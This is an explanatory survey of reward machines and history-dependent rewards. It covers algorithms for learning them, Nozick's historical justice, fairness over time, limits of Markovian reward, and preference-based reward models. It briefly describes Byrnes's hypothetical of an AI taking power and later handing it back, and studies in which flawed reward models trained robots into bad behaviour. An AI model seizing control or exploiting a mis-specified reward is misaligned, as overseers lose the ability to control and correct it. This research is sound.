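Algorithms can recover a history-dependent reward as a reward machine if the data include cases where different histories led to different rewards. Most also need someone to supply detectors for the relevant events. If the data lack such cases, many algorithms return a machine with too little memory, because they search for the smallest machine that fits. The designers wrote this bias toward simplicity into the algorithm, so its effects are easier to trace than those of a neural network's simplicity bias, which researchers have to infer from experiments.

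### From temporal logic to reward machines

Bacchus and colleagues, who objected to the Markov assumption in 1996, also proposed a way around it. They expressed rewards as formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the agent is at the treasure and visited the key zone earlier". Their algorithm turns a decision process with such rewards into an equivalent Markovian one, whose states include the necessary history. Standard planning methods can then solve it.

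Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. They observed that a programmer usually writes the reward function, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. One of their examples is an office where the agent earns 1 for delivering coffee without stepping on any decorations. The agent keeps track of the machine state u as well as the environment state s, and learns a value Q(s, u, a) for each action a in each combination of the two. After every step, it applies the update

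Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a)],

where r is the reward, s′ and u′ are the new states, α is the learning rate and γ discounts later rewards. Apart from the added u, this is ordinary Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward is Markovian over pairs of s and u, so the usual guarantee applies: the values converge to those of an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every pair.

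An agent that knows the machine can also learn about several of the machine's states from one step. Suppose it reaches the office without coffee and gets no reward. The machine specifies the reward for the same step with coffee, so the agent can update its values for that case too. By the time it first finds coffee, it has already learned how to reach the office.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) presents a method that saves more experience by learning the environment and the machine separately. Moving left from a given cell has the same result whether or not the agent has the key, so the agent needs to learn it only once. If the agent needs ten samples to learn the effect of an action in a grid with 225 cells, four actions and five machine states, learning every combination takes 225 × 5 ×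 4 × 10 = 45,000 samples. Learning the two parts separately takes 225 × 4 × 10 = 9,000 for the environment and 225 × 5 = 1,125 for the machine, which is deterministic and needs only one sample per case. In the paper's experiments, the method needed 10 to 100 times less experience than the alternatives, but the agent could observe the machine state throughout.

### Learning the machine

If nobody supplies the machine, the agent has to learn it. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, use a loop that many later methods share:

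1. Start with a guess, such as a machine with one state.
2. Use the guess to choose actions and update the Q-values, and record the events and rewards of each episode.
3. If the rewards in an episode differ from the machine's output, store the episode as a counterexample.
4. Find the smallest machine that reproduces all the stored episodes, and return to step 2.

For step 4, they write a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some machine with k states fits the stored episodes. They give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to such formulas, starting with k = 1 and adding a state whenever there is no solution. The problem is NP-complete and the search becomes too slow for large cases, so they also use a faster approximate method.

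In one of their tasks, a simulated car had to stop for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and not stop on priority roads. It received a reward only at the end of the trip. With the loop, the agent learned an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while two other methods earned almost nothing after up to two million steps. Xu and colleagues prove that the loop eventually reaches an optimal policy if the episodes are long enough and step 4 always finds a smallest machine.

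### When the smallest machine has too little memory

Xu and colleagues call their preference for the smallest machine an "Occam's razor strategy". Their algorithm therefore has, by design, the bias that neural networks have according to the few-states claim. The treasure task shows the effect of this bias when the data are incomplete. Suppose an agent has recorded traces A, B and C, and only later records D.

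| Trace | Events | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A | key, treasure | 0, 1 |
| B | nothing, key, key, treasure | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| C | key, nothing, treasure, treasure | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| D | nothing, treasure, treasure | 0, 0, 0 |

In traces A, B and C, the agent always collected the key before it reached the treasure. A one-state machine that outputs 1 for "treasure" and 0 for everything else reproduces all three traces, so the search stops at k = 1 and returns a state-based reward that ignores the key. Adding more traces like these, however many, would not change the result.

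Trace D rules this machine out, because a machine with only one state must give the same reward for every visit to the treasure, and the treasure earned 1 in A and 0 in D. The search therefore moves to two states, where only the intended machine fits all four traces. The treasure must earn 0 in the starting state and 1 in the other, since the reverse fails on C. Trace A then requires the key to move the machine out of its starting state, and D requires that nothing else does. B and C require the machine to stay in its second state afterwards.

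A shorter counterexample would be less informative. If the agent had gone to the treasure on its first step, earned 0 and stopped, a machine would still need a second state to fit the data. But a machine that rewards the treasure after any earlier event, even "nothing", would also fit, and that rule is a shortcut even though it depends on history.

An agent that acts on the one-state machine may find the counterexample by itself. Because the machine does not require the key, the agent goes straight to the treasure and receives no reward. The agent won't find the counterexample this way if the data are fixed, or if the best route passes through the key zone anyway.

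In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) found that a network without memory learned to deliver coffee in the office task as well as networks with memory did, because the shortest path to the office passed the coffee machine. In another task, the agent had to deliver coffee and mail, which it could collect in either order. The full reward machine needs four states, but the learned machines averaged about 3.2, because the agent sometimes settled on one order and never learned about the other. The agent still earned the maximum reward, so optimal behaviour doesn't prove that the learned machine is complete.

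In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and colleagues use a different criterion, which can favour more memory. They set a maximum number of states and look for the machine that best narrows down which event can come next. For each step in the data, they count the different events that ever follow the current event in the current machine state, and minimise the sum of the logarithms of these counts. They chose this criterion over finding the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards, because in the cookie domain that machine has no useful memory.

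In traces A to C, "nothing" is followed by "key" before the agent has the key and by "treasure" afterwards. A one-state machine has to allow both, while a machine that records the key needs to allow only one in each state. The criterion can therefore favour recording the key even when the rewards don't require it. The data would still contain no example of the reward for visiting the treasure without the key. The researchers' formula assigns missing cases a reward of 0, which happens to be correct here.

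When the search for a reward machine was limited to ten minutes, exact solvers usually did best on datasets of 1,000 steps, while local search, which repeatedly changes one transition at a time and keeps improvements, usually did best on datasets of a million steps. Agents that used the learned machines earned more reward than several standard deep reinforcement learning agents on three partially observable tasks.

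### Do the algorithms need event labels?

Both Xu et al. and Toro Icarte et al. assume a labelling function that reports events correctly. This is a strong assumption because whoever includes "key" in the list of events has already built in the information that the key might matter. Without that label, trace A becomes "nothing, treasure" with rewards 0 and 1, while trace D begins with the same two events but has rewards 0 and 0, so no deterministic machine of any size can reproduce both.

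Hyde and Santos remove this requirement for environments with a finite set of states and actions. Their algorithm searches for conflicts, cases where the same action led from the same state to the same next state but earned different rewards. It then uses integer programming, a method for optimising whole-number choices under constraints, to assign a machine state to each recorded step so that no conflict remains. The algorithm favours assignments with few machine states and few transitions between them. The transitions it selects act as the events.

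The agent behaved optimally in all four office tasks tested. The coffee delivery task required about four stored traces and 0.1 seconds of solving time, while the task of visiting four rooms in order required about 44 traces and 12,000 seconds.

Intermediate rewards made learning much faster. In a breakfast task, solving took about 4 seconds when cooking, eating and leaving each earned a reward, but about 1,100 seconds when the agent received the same total only at the end. For a longer version that included washing up, solving took about 154 seconds with intermediate rewards. With only a final reward, the researchers stopped the run after more than 100,000 seconds. Intermediate rewards help because the algorithm can use them to tell what has already happened, so it can resolve an early conflict first and use the result to explain later ones.

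Dewidar and Umili learn the events and the machine together from images or coordinates. A network gives the probability of each event, and a table gives the probability of each transition. If the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to "key", the machine has a 0.8 probability of being in the "has key" state, and it predicts a reward of 0.8 at the treasure. The whole calculation is smooth, so gradient descent can adjust the network and the table to reduce errors in the predicted rewards.

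Their agents generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, especially on tasks that required avoiding certain objects. The designer had to choose the number of events and machine states, and the experiments always used the correct number of events. Allowing 30 machine states instead of 5 made little difference to reward. The method does not explicitly favor small machines, so when several machines fit the data, the bias of gradient descent determines which one it learns. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) also presents a type of machine that needs no separate labelling function, and an algorithm for learning it.

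Some methods don't need rewards. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers the machine from the states an agent visits and the policy it follows. The method can also query how selected trajectories would continue, which reduces the data it needs. A related method, from *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), uses a solver to list every machine that explains the behaviour. In one task it found six, which differed only in how they numbered their states. In another task, the behaviour was ambiguous, and lowering the maximum number of states to three produced a smaller machine that also fit.

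| Method | What it needs | How it chooses a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Event labels and rewards | Fewest states that reproduce the rewards |
| Toro Icarte and colleagues | Event labels, rewards and a maximum number of states | Best predictions of possible next events |
| Hyde and Santos | Finite states and actions, and rewards | Fewest machine states, then fewest transitions between them |
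| Dewidar and Umili | Raw observations, rewards, and numbers of events and states | Smallest error in predicted rewards |
| Shehab and colleagues | Visited states and the agent's policy | Consistency with the agent's behaviour |

Another approach uses L*, a classic algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to questions about particular sequences, such as whether one earns a reward. The agent may have to produce a sequence to find the answer, which can be slow. Hyde and Santos note that an earlier method based on L* needed too much data to be efficient.

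### Noisy rewards and noisy events

Exact matching works badly if rewards vary at random. Suppose the treasure gives a reward of 0.95 on one visit and 1.02 on another. An algorithm that has to reproduce both numbers will search for a difference between the two histories and add states to represent it, even though the rewards differ only because of noise. If the histories contain exactly the same events, no reward machine can reproduce both numbers.

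*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) addresses this by attaching a probability distribution to each transition instead of a single number. Its algorithm must be given the maximum size of the noise, ε, and still looks for the smallest machine for which every observed reward lies within ε of the average the machine assigns to it. On two tasks with noisy rewards, it did much better than methods that ignored the noise.

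Noise can also hide the need for memory. Suppose the reward for reaching the treasure is anywhere from 0 to 1 if the agent has the key, and anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2 if it doesn't. The average rewards are quite different, but ε has to be 0.5 to allow for the wider range. A one-state machine with an average of 0.5 is then consistent with every possible reward, so the algorithm never adds a state to track the key. Corazza and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, and expect the assumption to hold in many practical settings.

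Errors in the event labels cause similar trouble. Verginis and colleagues, in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022), point out that when labels are wrong, there may be no reward machine that fits the data, so a search for one can keep adding states. They suggest limiting the number of states and returning to the last machine that worked.

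Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, instead calculate how likely it is that each event really occurred. This matters most for rare events. If the agent enters the key zone on 1 percent of steps and the detector is right 95 percent of the time, the probability that a reported key is real is only

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16.

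To choose a machine, they use a program that minimises

length of the rules + penalties for the traces that the rules fail to explain.

This resembles the description-length account of simplicity bias, in which a longer rule is preferred once it prevents enough errors. For example, if the rules for the key add 10 to the length and each unexplained trace adds a penalty of 3, the algorithm adds the key after four counterexamples but not after three. A single faulty detection therefore doesn't make the algorithm add a state, but a single genuine counterexample may not either. Parac and colleagues' agents performed about as well as agents with hand-written reward machines, and better than an agent with a recurrent network.

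### What no amount of data can show

Sometimes the available data can't reveal whether a process depends on history. In October 2026, Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out when data from a fixed policy can distinguish two candidate models. If both models assign the same probability to every history that the policy can produce, those probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule:

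(w × L(h)) / (w′ × L′(h)) = w / w′.

Here w and w′ are the initial probabilities of the two models, and L(h) and L′(h) are the probabilities of the observed history h under those models. The odds between the models remain at their initial value, however much data the policy produces.

The main example has two actions, "wait" and "run". In the model with memory, running reveals whether the first observation was "left" or "right". In the other model, running produces "left" or "right" at random. Waiting produces random observations in both, so an agent that always waits can't tell them apart, even though the model with memory enters its "left" state half the time and its "right" state the other half. Visiting every machine state is therefore not enough to distinguish the models. The agent also has to take the action whose result depends on the state. If it waits, sees "left", runs and sees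 "right", it has ruled out the model with memory.

Traces A to C have the same problem. If the policy always collects the key first, the one-state machine, which always rewards the treasure, predicts exactly the same rewards as the machine that requires the key. A learner that initially assigns the one-state machine three times the probability of the other will still do so after a million such traces, so its choice between them depends only on its initial preference for small machines.

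A policy chosen for good practical reasons can leave gaps in the data. Murjani and Patel describe a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery. The records can't show whether delays on that route persist into the next period, because the planner never uses it then. Sending one shipment on that route just after a late delivery would test this.

Their algorithm, PEC, finds such gaps by running the two models side by side from their initial states. It follows every step the policy might take and compares the models' predictions at each pair of states it reaches. If the predictions never differ for an action the policy can take, no data from that policy will separate the models. If they do differ, PEC returns the pair of states and the action, which together describe a test that would separate them. The basic version assumes the policy has the same actions available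 after every history, but the underlying theorem doesn't.

PEC agreed with an exhaustive check on 3,700 pairs of models, and it examined about a million pairs of states in under five seconds. In three of the four test environments, data from the original policy were not enough to separate the candidate models, but adding the experiment that PEC identified separated them each time. PEC compares only two models that have already been specified. Deciding whether data are enough to identify one model from a large class is still an open problem.

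### A memory that people can read

People have to interpret the numbers in a neural reward model's hidden state. Early and colleagues could see where their LSTM represented the key partly because they had limited its hidden state to two numbers. In a reward machine with labelled events, a designer can check whether any transition depends on the key.

A designer can also run a learned machine side by side with an intended one, as PEC does, to find the shortest sequence of events on which their rewards differ. For the one-state treasure machine, that sequence is a visit to the treasure without the key. If nobody has written down the intended machine, the designer can compare two learned machines that both fit the data and ask a person which reward is right where they disagree.

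These checks cover the machine but not the detectors that supply its events. If a neural network outputs "key" whenever the lit lamp is visible, the machine will look correct but give the wrong reward once the lamp is no longer reliable. The shortcut is then in the labelling function. In Dewidar and Umili's method, the learned events have no names, so someone has to find out what each one responds to before interpreting the machine.

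## Which human values depend on how a situation came about?

Ownership, promises, consent, punishment and fair turn-taking all depend on history if "state" means only what an onlooker can observe now. They become state-based if the state also includes the relevant facts about the past. A system learning these values therefore needs access to those facts, only some of which can be inferred from the present situation.

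In each row of the table, an onlooker would see the same thing in both cases, but most people would judge the cases differently.

| What an onlooker sees | One history | Another history |
|---|---|---|
| A woman rides a bicycle | She bought it | She stole it |
| A man spends Saturday at home | He had promised to help a friend move | He had promised nothing |
| A surgeon operates on an unconscious patient | The patient agreed beforehand | The surgeon assumed the patient would agree |
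| A man sits in a prison cell | He committed the crime | A court convicted him by mistake |
| Ben washes the dishes | Ann washed them yesterday | Ben washed them yesterday |

Tracking the relevant history often takes only a small memory. A promise needs one bit, which switches on when a man makes the promise to a friend and off when he keeps it or the friend releases him. Ownership of one bicycle among n people needs n + 1 machine states, one for each possible owner and one for "nobody". Punishment may also require a quantity, such as how much of a sentence a prisoner has served.

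### Historical and end-result principles

The usual philosophical terms for this difference come from Robert Nozick's *Distributive Justice* (1974). Nozick calls a principle of justice historical if past actions or circumstances can entitle people to different things. Under an end-result principle, the justice of a distribution depends only on its structure, such as total happiness or how equal the shares are. A world in which Ann has ten units and Ben has five is then as just as one in which Ann has five and Ben has ten. Nozick objects that most people consider what prisoners did when deciding whether their low share is just.

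Nozick's own theory is historical. People are entitled to a thing if they acquired it justly when nobody owned it, or if someone entitled to it transferred it to them justly. A third principle covers how to put right past violations of the first two. The rules for acquisition and transfer work like the update rule of an automaton:

ownerₜ = δ(ownerₜ₋₁, eventₜ).

A sale or gift by the owner changes who owns a thing, while a theft changes only who holds it. Whether the present situation is just depends on what actually happened, not on whether a just sequence of events could have led to it. A thief has no right to goods that his victims could have given him but didn't. Correcting past injustice takes more memory, because it depends on who wronged whom and whether anyone has compensated the victim. Nozick leaves the details of all three principles open, so this account isn't enough to write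 the full machine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* singles out John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off, as a target of Nozick's critique. Nozick's best-known argument against principles of this kind starts from any distribution the reader considers just. A million basketball fans then each choose to pay Wilt Chamberlain 25 cents, giving him $250,000. Nozick argues that if the starting point was just and every step was voluntary, the unequal result is just too. An egalitarian can reply that the original shares never included an unlimited right to pass them on. But many egalitarians also think that people should be in prison only if they are guilty, which depends on what they did in the past, so the case for history-dependent values doesn't depend on Nozick's view of property.

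Nozick also criticises "patterned" principles, which make shares vary with some trait such as need or merit. Some of these principles are also historical, such as distribution by moral merit, which depends on what people have done. Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, likewise notes that not all patterned principles look only at the present moment.

### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists judge acts by their results. They can accept that people react differently to the pairs in the table and still deny that the past matters in itself.

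One reply is that the past matters through its effects. The stolen bicycle's owner misses it, and letting thieves keep bicycles encourages theft. Broken promises make it harder for people to rely on each other, and punishing the guilty deters crime better than punishing people at random. On this view, the two cases in each pair only look identical, because they differ in someone's memories or in what will happen next. A harder case for this view is a promise to a dying friend that nobody else heard. Someone who thinks this promise still binds cares about history itself. A consequentialist can answer that a firm habit of keeping promises has good effects overall, or that breaking this one does no harm.

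Consequentialists can also include the past in the state. If the description of the bicycle includes "belongs to Ann", they can condemn the thief using a rule about present facts. The bit *k* did the same for the key in the treasure task. But "belongs to Ann" is true only because of earlier events, so something still has to track events and update the label.

These replies matter for a system that learns values. If only effects count, the system may need the past to predict them, but it doesn't need a separate rule about the past. If history counts in itself, even perfect predictions of the future wouldn't capture everything people value.

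### Whose turn is it?

It can take several decisions to treat people fairly. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, describe an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. A series of bookings can suit everyone even though no single booking does. The evaluator counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of restaurant, records the counts after every ten dinners, and multiplies all the recorded counts. A single zero makes the whole score zero, so the assistant can't neglect anyone for long.

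With two friends and 20 dinners, the order of the bookings changes the score even though the final totals are the same:

| Bookings | Counts after 10 dinners | Counts after 20 dinners | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between Ann's and Ben's choice | 5 and 5 | 10 and 10 | 2,500 |
| Ten for Ann, then ten for Ben | 10 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 0 |

Klassen and colleagues point out that a robot delivering goods to a group will seem to ignore some people halfway through each round, so it may be better to check for fairness only when a round is complete. They also note that a system trying to score well on fairness will generally have to remember something about the past.

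Taking turns depends on history. When people alternate between two restaurants, the right one for tonight depends on where they went last week. Yet Nozick classes rules that give people more now because they had less before as end-result principles. Such rules consider people's past shares, but not how they came to have them. Nozick's historical principles are therefore only some of the rules that depend on history.

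### What a Markovian reward cannot express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that Markovian rewards cannot express some tasks. In its main example, an agent has two actions and must choose a different one in each of two states. Sharing the dishes has the same structure. Suppose one person washes up each day, the state is the day (Saturday or Sunday), and Ann and Ben must each do it once, in either order. Let p and q be the rewards for choosing Ann and Ben on Saturday, v and w the rewards for choosing them on Sunday, and γ the discount on Sunday's reward.

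| Saturday | Sunday | Fair? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ben | yes | p + γw |
| Ben | Ann | yes | q + γv |
| Ann | Ann | no | p + γv |
| Ben | Ben | no | q + γw |

The two fair totals add up to p + q + γ(v + w), and so do the two unfair ones. No choice of rewards can therefore make both fair plans earn more than both unfair plans, because the fair totals would then have a larger sum.

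A Markovian reward can still make one fair plan the best, for example by giving 1 if Ann washes up on Saturday and 1 if Ben does on Sunday. But without discounting, the equally fair plan in which Ben goes first earns 0, while each unfair plan earns 1. If Ann went first every weekend in the training data, this state-based rule would fit the data perfectly and would be a shortcut. Adding one bit to the state to record who washed up on Saturday solves the problem, because the reward can then be 1 on Sunday for choosing the other person.

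Abel and colleagues also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, they found sets that no Markovian reward could express. Random sets of policies aren't a sample of human values, so the experiment doesn't show how many values have this problem.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give an exact condition. Suppose someone's preferences over histories satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, so that a utility function u represents them. A Markovian reward then exists if and only if, for every event t and any two continuations A and B,

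u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. An earlier event can weaken a preference between two continuations, but it can't reverse it. The dishes violate this condition, since Ann's turn on Saturday makes Ben the better choice on Sunday, and Ben's turn makes Ann the better choice. Theft violates it too. If the woman paid for the bicycle, people would rather she rode it home than gave it back to the shop, and if she stole it, they would prefer the opposite.

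Without this condition, a history-dependent reward still exists. It equals the change in utility from each new event, but computing it may require a complete memory of the past.

### Combining people and aims

Further limits appear when one reward has to serve several people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single Markovian reward can rank policies by several objectives only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them. Putting the worst-off person first is usually not a weighted sum. Suppose three policies give Ann and Ben expected totals of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5). With weights a and b, ranking the equal split first requires

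5a + 5b > 10a and 5a + 5b > 10b,

so b would have to be greater than a and a greater than b. An agent that follows the worst-off rule may also need to know what each person has received so far. Aversion to risk can have the same effect, because whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned.

Skalse and Abate also discuss tasks that depend on what could happen, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent has to keep an option open but need not use it. An ordinary reward can express this task in any one known environment, but no single ordinary reward expresses it in every environment. A record of past events wouldn't be enough either, because it doesn't show which options were available. Consent seems to depend on both past events and available options, such as whether a patient said "yes" and whether the patient could have refused.

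People who differ only in patience create another problem. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that, under several axioms of rational choice, no Markovian reward can in general combine objectives with different discount factors. The same problem can arise within one person who wants both to play and to work. In Pitis's example, a day of play is worth 0.5 and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value per day. Adding up both kinds of value gives:

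- 1.00 for playing forever.
- 3.00 for working forever.
- 3.20 for playing today and working from tomorrow.

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work tomorrow. But tomorrow the same calculation favours another day of play, so the agent never works and ends up following the worst of these plans.

Pitis's solution gives each objective a weight and multiplies it by that objective's discount factor every day. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing for one more day first is worth

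0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68,

so the agent starts work. With fixed discount factors, the weights depend only on how many days have passed, so the agent needs a clock and no record of what it did. That is a much weaker dependence on history than ownership has. The solution also ties the agent to the priorities of the first day. Pitis considers this unfair to later decision-makers, and suggests letting the influence of early preferences fade.

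### Preferences over states and over histories

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act on human values, disagree about how much a system's goals should depend on how a situation came about. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah (2018) considers a system that learns a utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. Shah allows this function to depend on history, and notes that rewards in reinforcement learning typically depend only on states.

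Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, contrasts preferences about future states with all other preferences. Byrnes wants an AI that lets people switch it off, and suggests that it should score its plans partly by how well they fit the idea "the humans will remain in control". An AI could satisfy "the humans will end up in control" by taking power now and handing it back later, but people would not have been in control throughout, even if the final state were the same. Byrnes's distinction concerns plans for the future, while ownership and promises concern the past. Once a plan is complete, though, whether the humans remained in control also depends on past events.

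Byrnes considers it an open question how an AI would learn such a concept. One commenter objected that the proposal is too vague to assess without a mathematical definition. Another pointed out that earlier work on switching off AI systems had already used history-dependent rewards.

A more general objection, which Byrnes credits to another of Shah's posts, is that if there is no limit on what people may prefer about whole histories, those preferences can justify any behaviour, and nothing a person does can count as a mistake. Suppose a restaurant customer repeatedly pays a cent to swap between a pineapple pizza and a mushroom one. They are wasting money if they care only about which pizza they end up with, but if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth, they are paying for entertainment.

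Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that Markovian rewards can't easily express the desire to keep a promise unless the state already records the relevant history. A utility function over unrestricted histories can express it, but is so flexible that it is hard to infer from behaviour. For example, someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples more, or may have a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend temporal logics and reward machines, which can express preferences about sequences of events and still have enough structure for a system to learn those preferences.

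Limiting the number of machine states shows how such structure helps. Two states are enough to record whether a promise is outstanding, but not to single out an arbitrary sequence of a thousand purchases. However, the limit can also lead a system to leave out a condition that matters. A system trained only on examples of people helping after they promised to might learn that people always ought to help, whether or not they promised, much as the algorithms left the key out of the treasure rule.

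### Marks that the past leaves in the present

What a network can learn about these values depends partly on the evidence that past events leave. A purchase may leave a receipt, a promise may leave a message, and a patient's consent may leave a signed form. People's memories are also evidence, but a network can use them only if someone reports them. Some events leave no usable evidence, such as a spoken promise that both people have forgotten.

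| What the past leaves | Network receives only the present | Network also receives the relevant events |
|---|---|---|
| A mark that is always accurate | It can learn a rule about the mark | A rule about the mark and a rule about the events both fit |
| A mark that is sometimes missing or forged | It makes mistakes in those cases | The rule about the events fits better, but may be harder to learn |
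| No mark | It can't tell the cases apart | Only a rule about the events fits |

The top right cell describes the treasure task with the lamp. If every honest buyer in the training data has a receipt and no thief does, "approve if there is a receipt" fits the data as well as "approve if the person paid". Only a cue-conflict test, in which some receipts are forged or lost, would show which rule a trained model follows.

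A rule about a mark isn't always a shortcut. In land registration systems of the kind used in Australia, registration itself generally makes someone the owner, so a rule that checks the register is close to the intended one. A shop receipt, by contrast, is only evidence of a sale, so a rule that checks for receipts gives the wrong answer for thieves who forge them and for buyers who have thrown theirs away.

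Even a long record of the past may omit the fact that matters. Nozick says that some of the information people consider relevant is "reflected, unrecoverably" in past distributions. A daily log of who has the bicycle would show it passing from Ann to Ben in the same way whether Ben bought it, received it as a gift or stole it. Unless something records whether Ann agreed, neither a reward machine of any size nor a neural network can use the log to tell these cases apart.

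## Do models trained on human judgements learn the history-dependent part?

A reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score behaviour, can learn how those judgements depend on past events only if its input includes those events and they affect the judgements in enough of its training examples. When such examples are rare, a model that ignores the past can still pass ordinary accuracy tests. Its errors matter because developers train agents to maximise the model's scores, and that training tends to lead agents to behaviour the model scores wrongly.

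### Reward models with and without memory

Early and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward model on the key task, the timed treasure task and three others. In the first of these three, the treasure moved. In the second, the reward depended on the time spent in a charging zone. In the third, a spacecraft had to spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off again and hover. Each model learned from the total rewards of whole episodes. The memoryless model predicted these totals very poorly, while the best models with memory predicted them accurately.

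Predicting the total reward well didn't guarantee accurate rewards for individual steps, which agents need for training. On the key task, the LSTM design that predicted totals best had an error of 0.010 on individual steps, nearly as high as the memoryless model's 0.011. The other two designs had errors of 0.001 and 0.002. The best design overall also produced the best agents, which on two tasks outperformed agents trained on the true reward. These agents also received the reward model's hidden state, so they didn't have to learn a memory of their own.

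The labels in these experiments came from known reward rules. To imitate human error, Early and colleagues swapped the labels of some episodes. In nearly every comparison, their best design outperformed the memoryless model trained on correct labels until they swapped at least 30 percent of the labels. But people also make systematic errors, which random swaps don't reproduce.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used real human judgements, although the people were the researchers themselves. They watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that

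P(people prefer A to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

where R is the sum of the predicted rewards for all the steps in a clip. If R(A) is 1 higher than R(B), the model predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people actually made more probable.

Most earlier work calculated each step's reward from that step alone. The Preference Transformer uses all the earlier steps in the clip, and gives some steps more weight than others. The researchers trained agents on each kind of reward model and measured how well they did the intended task:

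| Tasks | True reward | Memoryless reward model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a four-legged robot through mazes | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopping and walking | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The LSTM also had memory but did little better than the memoryless model in the mazes, so memory alone wasn't enough. The Preference Transformer also did well when the labels came from a memoryless rule, so some of its advantage is probably unrelated to history in human judgements. Teaching a simulated robot to do a double backflip was a better test of memory, because the judgement depends on how many times the robot has already turned. Using 300 human comparisons, the robot learned the double backflip when the Preference Transformer supplied the reward, but not when a memoryless model did.

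*PrefMMT* (2024) extends this idea by modelling how states and actions interact over time. But reward models of this kind have the same trouble with long sequences as other transformers. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the Preference Transformer fails on episodes longer than its training clips. One workaround is to cut a 1,000-step episode into five pieces of 200 steps, but the rewards then rise and fall in a repeating pattern. Each piece is also scored without the steps before it, so a theft at step 190 could not affect the reward at step 210.

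Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, propose learning from a score that a person gives at the end of each episode, which can reflect anything that happened in it. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also asks people for the reasons behind their choices. A reason such as "took it without asking" could direct the model to the event that mattered. However, the method still adds up a reward for each step, and comparisons of totals don't determine how to divide a total among the steps. For example, a penalty of 1 at the moment of a theft fits the same comparisons as a penalty of 1 at the end of the episode.

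### Accurate reward models that train bad behaviour

A reward model can predict human choices well and still reward the wrong thing. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained memoryless reward models for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 comparisons per task labelled from a known true reward. They then trained one set of robots on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

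| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front during training. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so robots moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The reward model scored this behaviour above successful feeding, so the fault lay in the model rather than in the robots' training.

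Accuracy did not reliably predict these failures. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the labels, some reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy produced worse behaviour than models that were trained on less data and had 98.5 percent accuracy. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem reward confusion because it is the causal confusion seen in imitation learning, but in reward models.

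Two of Tien and colleagues' other experiments are more relevant to history-dependent rules. In one, they hid the position of the food from the reward model. Robots trained on its rewards brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97 to 4 percent. Robots with the same limited view succeeded 99 percent of the time when they trained on the true reward. An agent can therefore have enough information to behave well even when the reward model has too little to reward good behaviour. The same problem would arise if good behaviour depended on a past event that was missing from the reward model's input.

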